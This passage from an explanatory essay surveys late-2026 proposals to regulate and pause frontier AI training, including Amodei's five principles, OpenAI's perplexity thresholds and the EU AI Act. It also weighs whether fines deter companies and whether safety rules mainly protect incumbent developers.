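An informal agreement would also be hard to enforce. If one company secretly resumed training, the others might find out only when it released a better model, and no court would penalize it for breaking its word. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that their company makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Amodei supports voluntary efforts but argues that one company breaking its commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

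Some developers would stay outside any deal. If open models are about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimates, a 90-day stop by the leading American companies alone would cut their lead to about a month. The lead might shrink less if the outsiders had been learning from the leaders' newest models through distillation.

A national law would bind newcomers at home but not developers abroad. Amodei would address this by protecting the American lead: blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres from China, and acting more firmly against distillation.

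### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He asked for a law that would slow it down instead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his five principles, which would apply only to frontier developers:

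1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, an arrangement modelled on bank supervision.
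4. For the first 60 to 90 days, a much more capable model could not help develop later frontier models, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values.

Anthropic had long supported risk assessments for models that companies sell. The new principles also cover training and internal deployment, where decisions are hardest for markets to correct.

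The waiting period would matter more as AI speeds up research. Suppose a developer can't start building its next model until it is allowed to use the last one. The table uses invented building times to show how many models the developer could finish in a year.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

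If AI made the developer four times as fast, a 90-day wait would return it to its original pace of three models a year. The 14-day wait in Anthropic's experiment would still allow about eight.

The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. A developer might also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which made a model "much more capable" than the last, so an agency would have to measure progress across several models, not just from one to the next.

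Some critics want stricter rules than Amodei has proposed. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), AI safety experts argue that his plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would leave less room for a regulator to approve one slightly riskier model after another. But officials would still have to recognise, before a training run finished, that it would produce banned AI.

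### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman published their proposal on the same day as Amodei's. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had similarly suggested that developers could agree to cap how much AI's abilities grew each year.

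OpenAI's chief scientist had already proposed a way to measure the thresholds. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommended perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen before. For N tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is

−(1/N) Σ log p_i

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower score.

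The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that OpenAI observed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity at scores below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.8 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 45%. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

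He wants developers to commit to stopping at an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he named neither a first limit nor a date. Developers can track perplexity during training, so they could stop a run before the model did anything.

However, perplexity measures progress only in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Scores also depend on a developer's data and on how its models divide text into tokens, so a score of 0.7 at one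 company may not be comparable to a 0.7 at another. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements.

Publishing the scores also carries a risk. Pachocki accepts that publication gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, companies may take fewer precautions when they can see how close their rivals are.

Tests for the other dangers are at an early stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the most important requirements in a governance proposal from June relied on things that did not yet exist, including evaluation methods, measures of self-improvement and loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. Developing these would take years. Until then, a regulator with the power to block a training run would have to rely heavily on judgment, and companies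 would have good grounds to dispute its decisions.

### What binds the companies now

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest penalties already in law. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, secure them against hackers and report serious incidents. The EU can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these duties mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, so they give officials little control over a model that a developer uses only internally.

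In the United States, federal legislation has largely stalled. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. States have acted first. The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315). Such laws make it easier to criticise a company, but the company can comply without changing much. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate policy "for real".

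Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary.

| Measure | Who has to follow it | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Not directly |
| State transparency laws | Large developers the laws cover | No, they mainly require disclosure |
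| White House accord | Nobody, though six companies signed it | Only if a signatory chose to stop |
| Amodei's principles | Every US frontier developer, if Congress agreed | Yes, by a regulator's order |
| Pachocki's limits | Developers that joined | Yes, if they kept their promise |

### Is a fine only another price?

A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. For Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, that would be about $2 billion. Suppose a rule delayed the release of a finished model by 90 days, and each month of delay cost $1 billion, the invented figure used earlier. Ignoring the rule would save the company $3 billion and bring a fine of at most about $2 billion. If the company put its chance of being fined at one in four, the expected fine would be $500 million, and it would profit from ignoring any delay longer than about two weeks.

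To deter a company that cares only about money, a fine must exceed the company's gain from breaking the rule divided by the chance that it has to pay. In this example, that threshold is $12 billion, or about 18% of Anthropic's annual revenue. In June, Anthropic proposed penalties that would be tied to global revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). If every violation were fined, starting at $2 billion and doubling each time, a company would gain from the first violation but lose from the second.

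A small fine can even be worse than none. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Some centres introduced a small fine for lateness and others did not. More parents came late at the centres with the fine, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped it. The fine may have made the extra time seem like a service parents could buy, so they no longer felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting. Or parents may not have known the consequences of often being late, and learned from the fine that they were mild.

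Companies are less likely than parents to feel guilty, and they already compare costs. But some researchers and directors object to dangerous plans because they think they are wrong, and a modest fine would let managers reply that the company had budgeted for the penalty. The study tested only a small fine, so it is no reason to expect a very large one to encourage violations.

A small, fixed fine works like a licence if paying it settles the matter. Fines deter a company when they exceed the expected gain, rise with each offence and leave the company still obliged to stop. The EU has some power of this kind, because it can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and fine one that refuses. A regulator that could block a training run, as Amodei proposes, would go further, because the company could not pay to continue.

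Someone would still have to know the run was under way, which is one reason for placing evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz points out that the major developers already test their models before release, so a duty to test adds little unless a bad result has consequences. Amodei would also keep the threat of lawsuits. His plan would leave a company liable even if it had followed every rule, unlike the verification laws that give certified developers an advantage in court.

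### Would the rules protect the public or the leading companies?

Safety rules could also protect large developers from cheaper competitors. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, argues in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums but have little to stop customers from switching to rivals. He thinks many of the industry's safety concerns are sincere, but he doesn't want governments to let the companies "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers called for slower progress just as Chinese open models were undercutting their prices. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic's earlier warnings about self-improvement, in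 June, came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares.

Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, left Google to warn about it. Amodei discussed the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of developers to prevent an arms race.

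This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell products, and that Amodei believes in it. It is weaker evidence that everyone else who wants rules believes in it too. The same adviser recalled that Brockman had responded to the coalition idea by asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. In 2026, Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for shared limits. He may have changed his mind as the technology advanced, or shared limits may now suit OpenAI better.

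Alexander's evidence also does not answer von Thun's main objection, because someone who sincerely fears AI can still prefer the safety rules that most hurt competitors. Von Thun supports regulation and cites the EU's AI Act as an example, but he worries that the companies might write the rules. It is therefore more informative to examine the specific rules they ask for than to ask whether they are sincere.

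Parts of Amodei's plan would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. He would exempt smaller developers, let states pass stricter laws and leave Anthropic open to lawsuits. A long wait before a new model could help build its successor would most burden companies whose models are already good at research. His demand to cut off China's access to chips is consistent with either concern for safety or self-interest, since it would hold back both a possible danger and a source of cheap competition.

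Lawfare reports that bills have tried to spare smaller developers by applying only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but that start-ups dispute whether this frees them from the burden. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a company can train a powerful model and give it away. A threshold based on tested abilities would treat equally dangerous models alike, though it would make small developers pay for more tests. If large companies helped fund those tests through a neutral body, they would give up a cost advantage that a cartel would want to keep.

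Lobbying records could provide better evidence than essays. Researchers could compare the amendments a company seeks in private with the principles it supports in public, and check whether it still supports a bill after legislators remove the parts that hurt its rivals. They could also check whether its support for a rule changes when it gains or loses the lead, because a leader may want to keep newcomers out and a company that has fallen behind may want to slow the leader. Anthropic could supply some evidence before Congress acts by extending its 14-day wait to the 60 days it wants the law to require.
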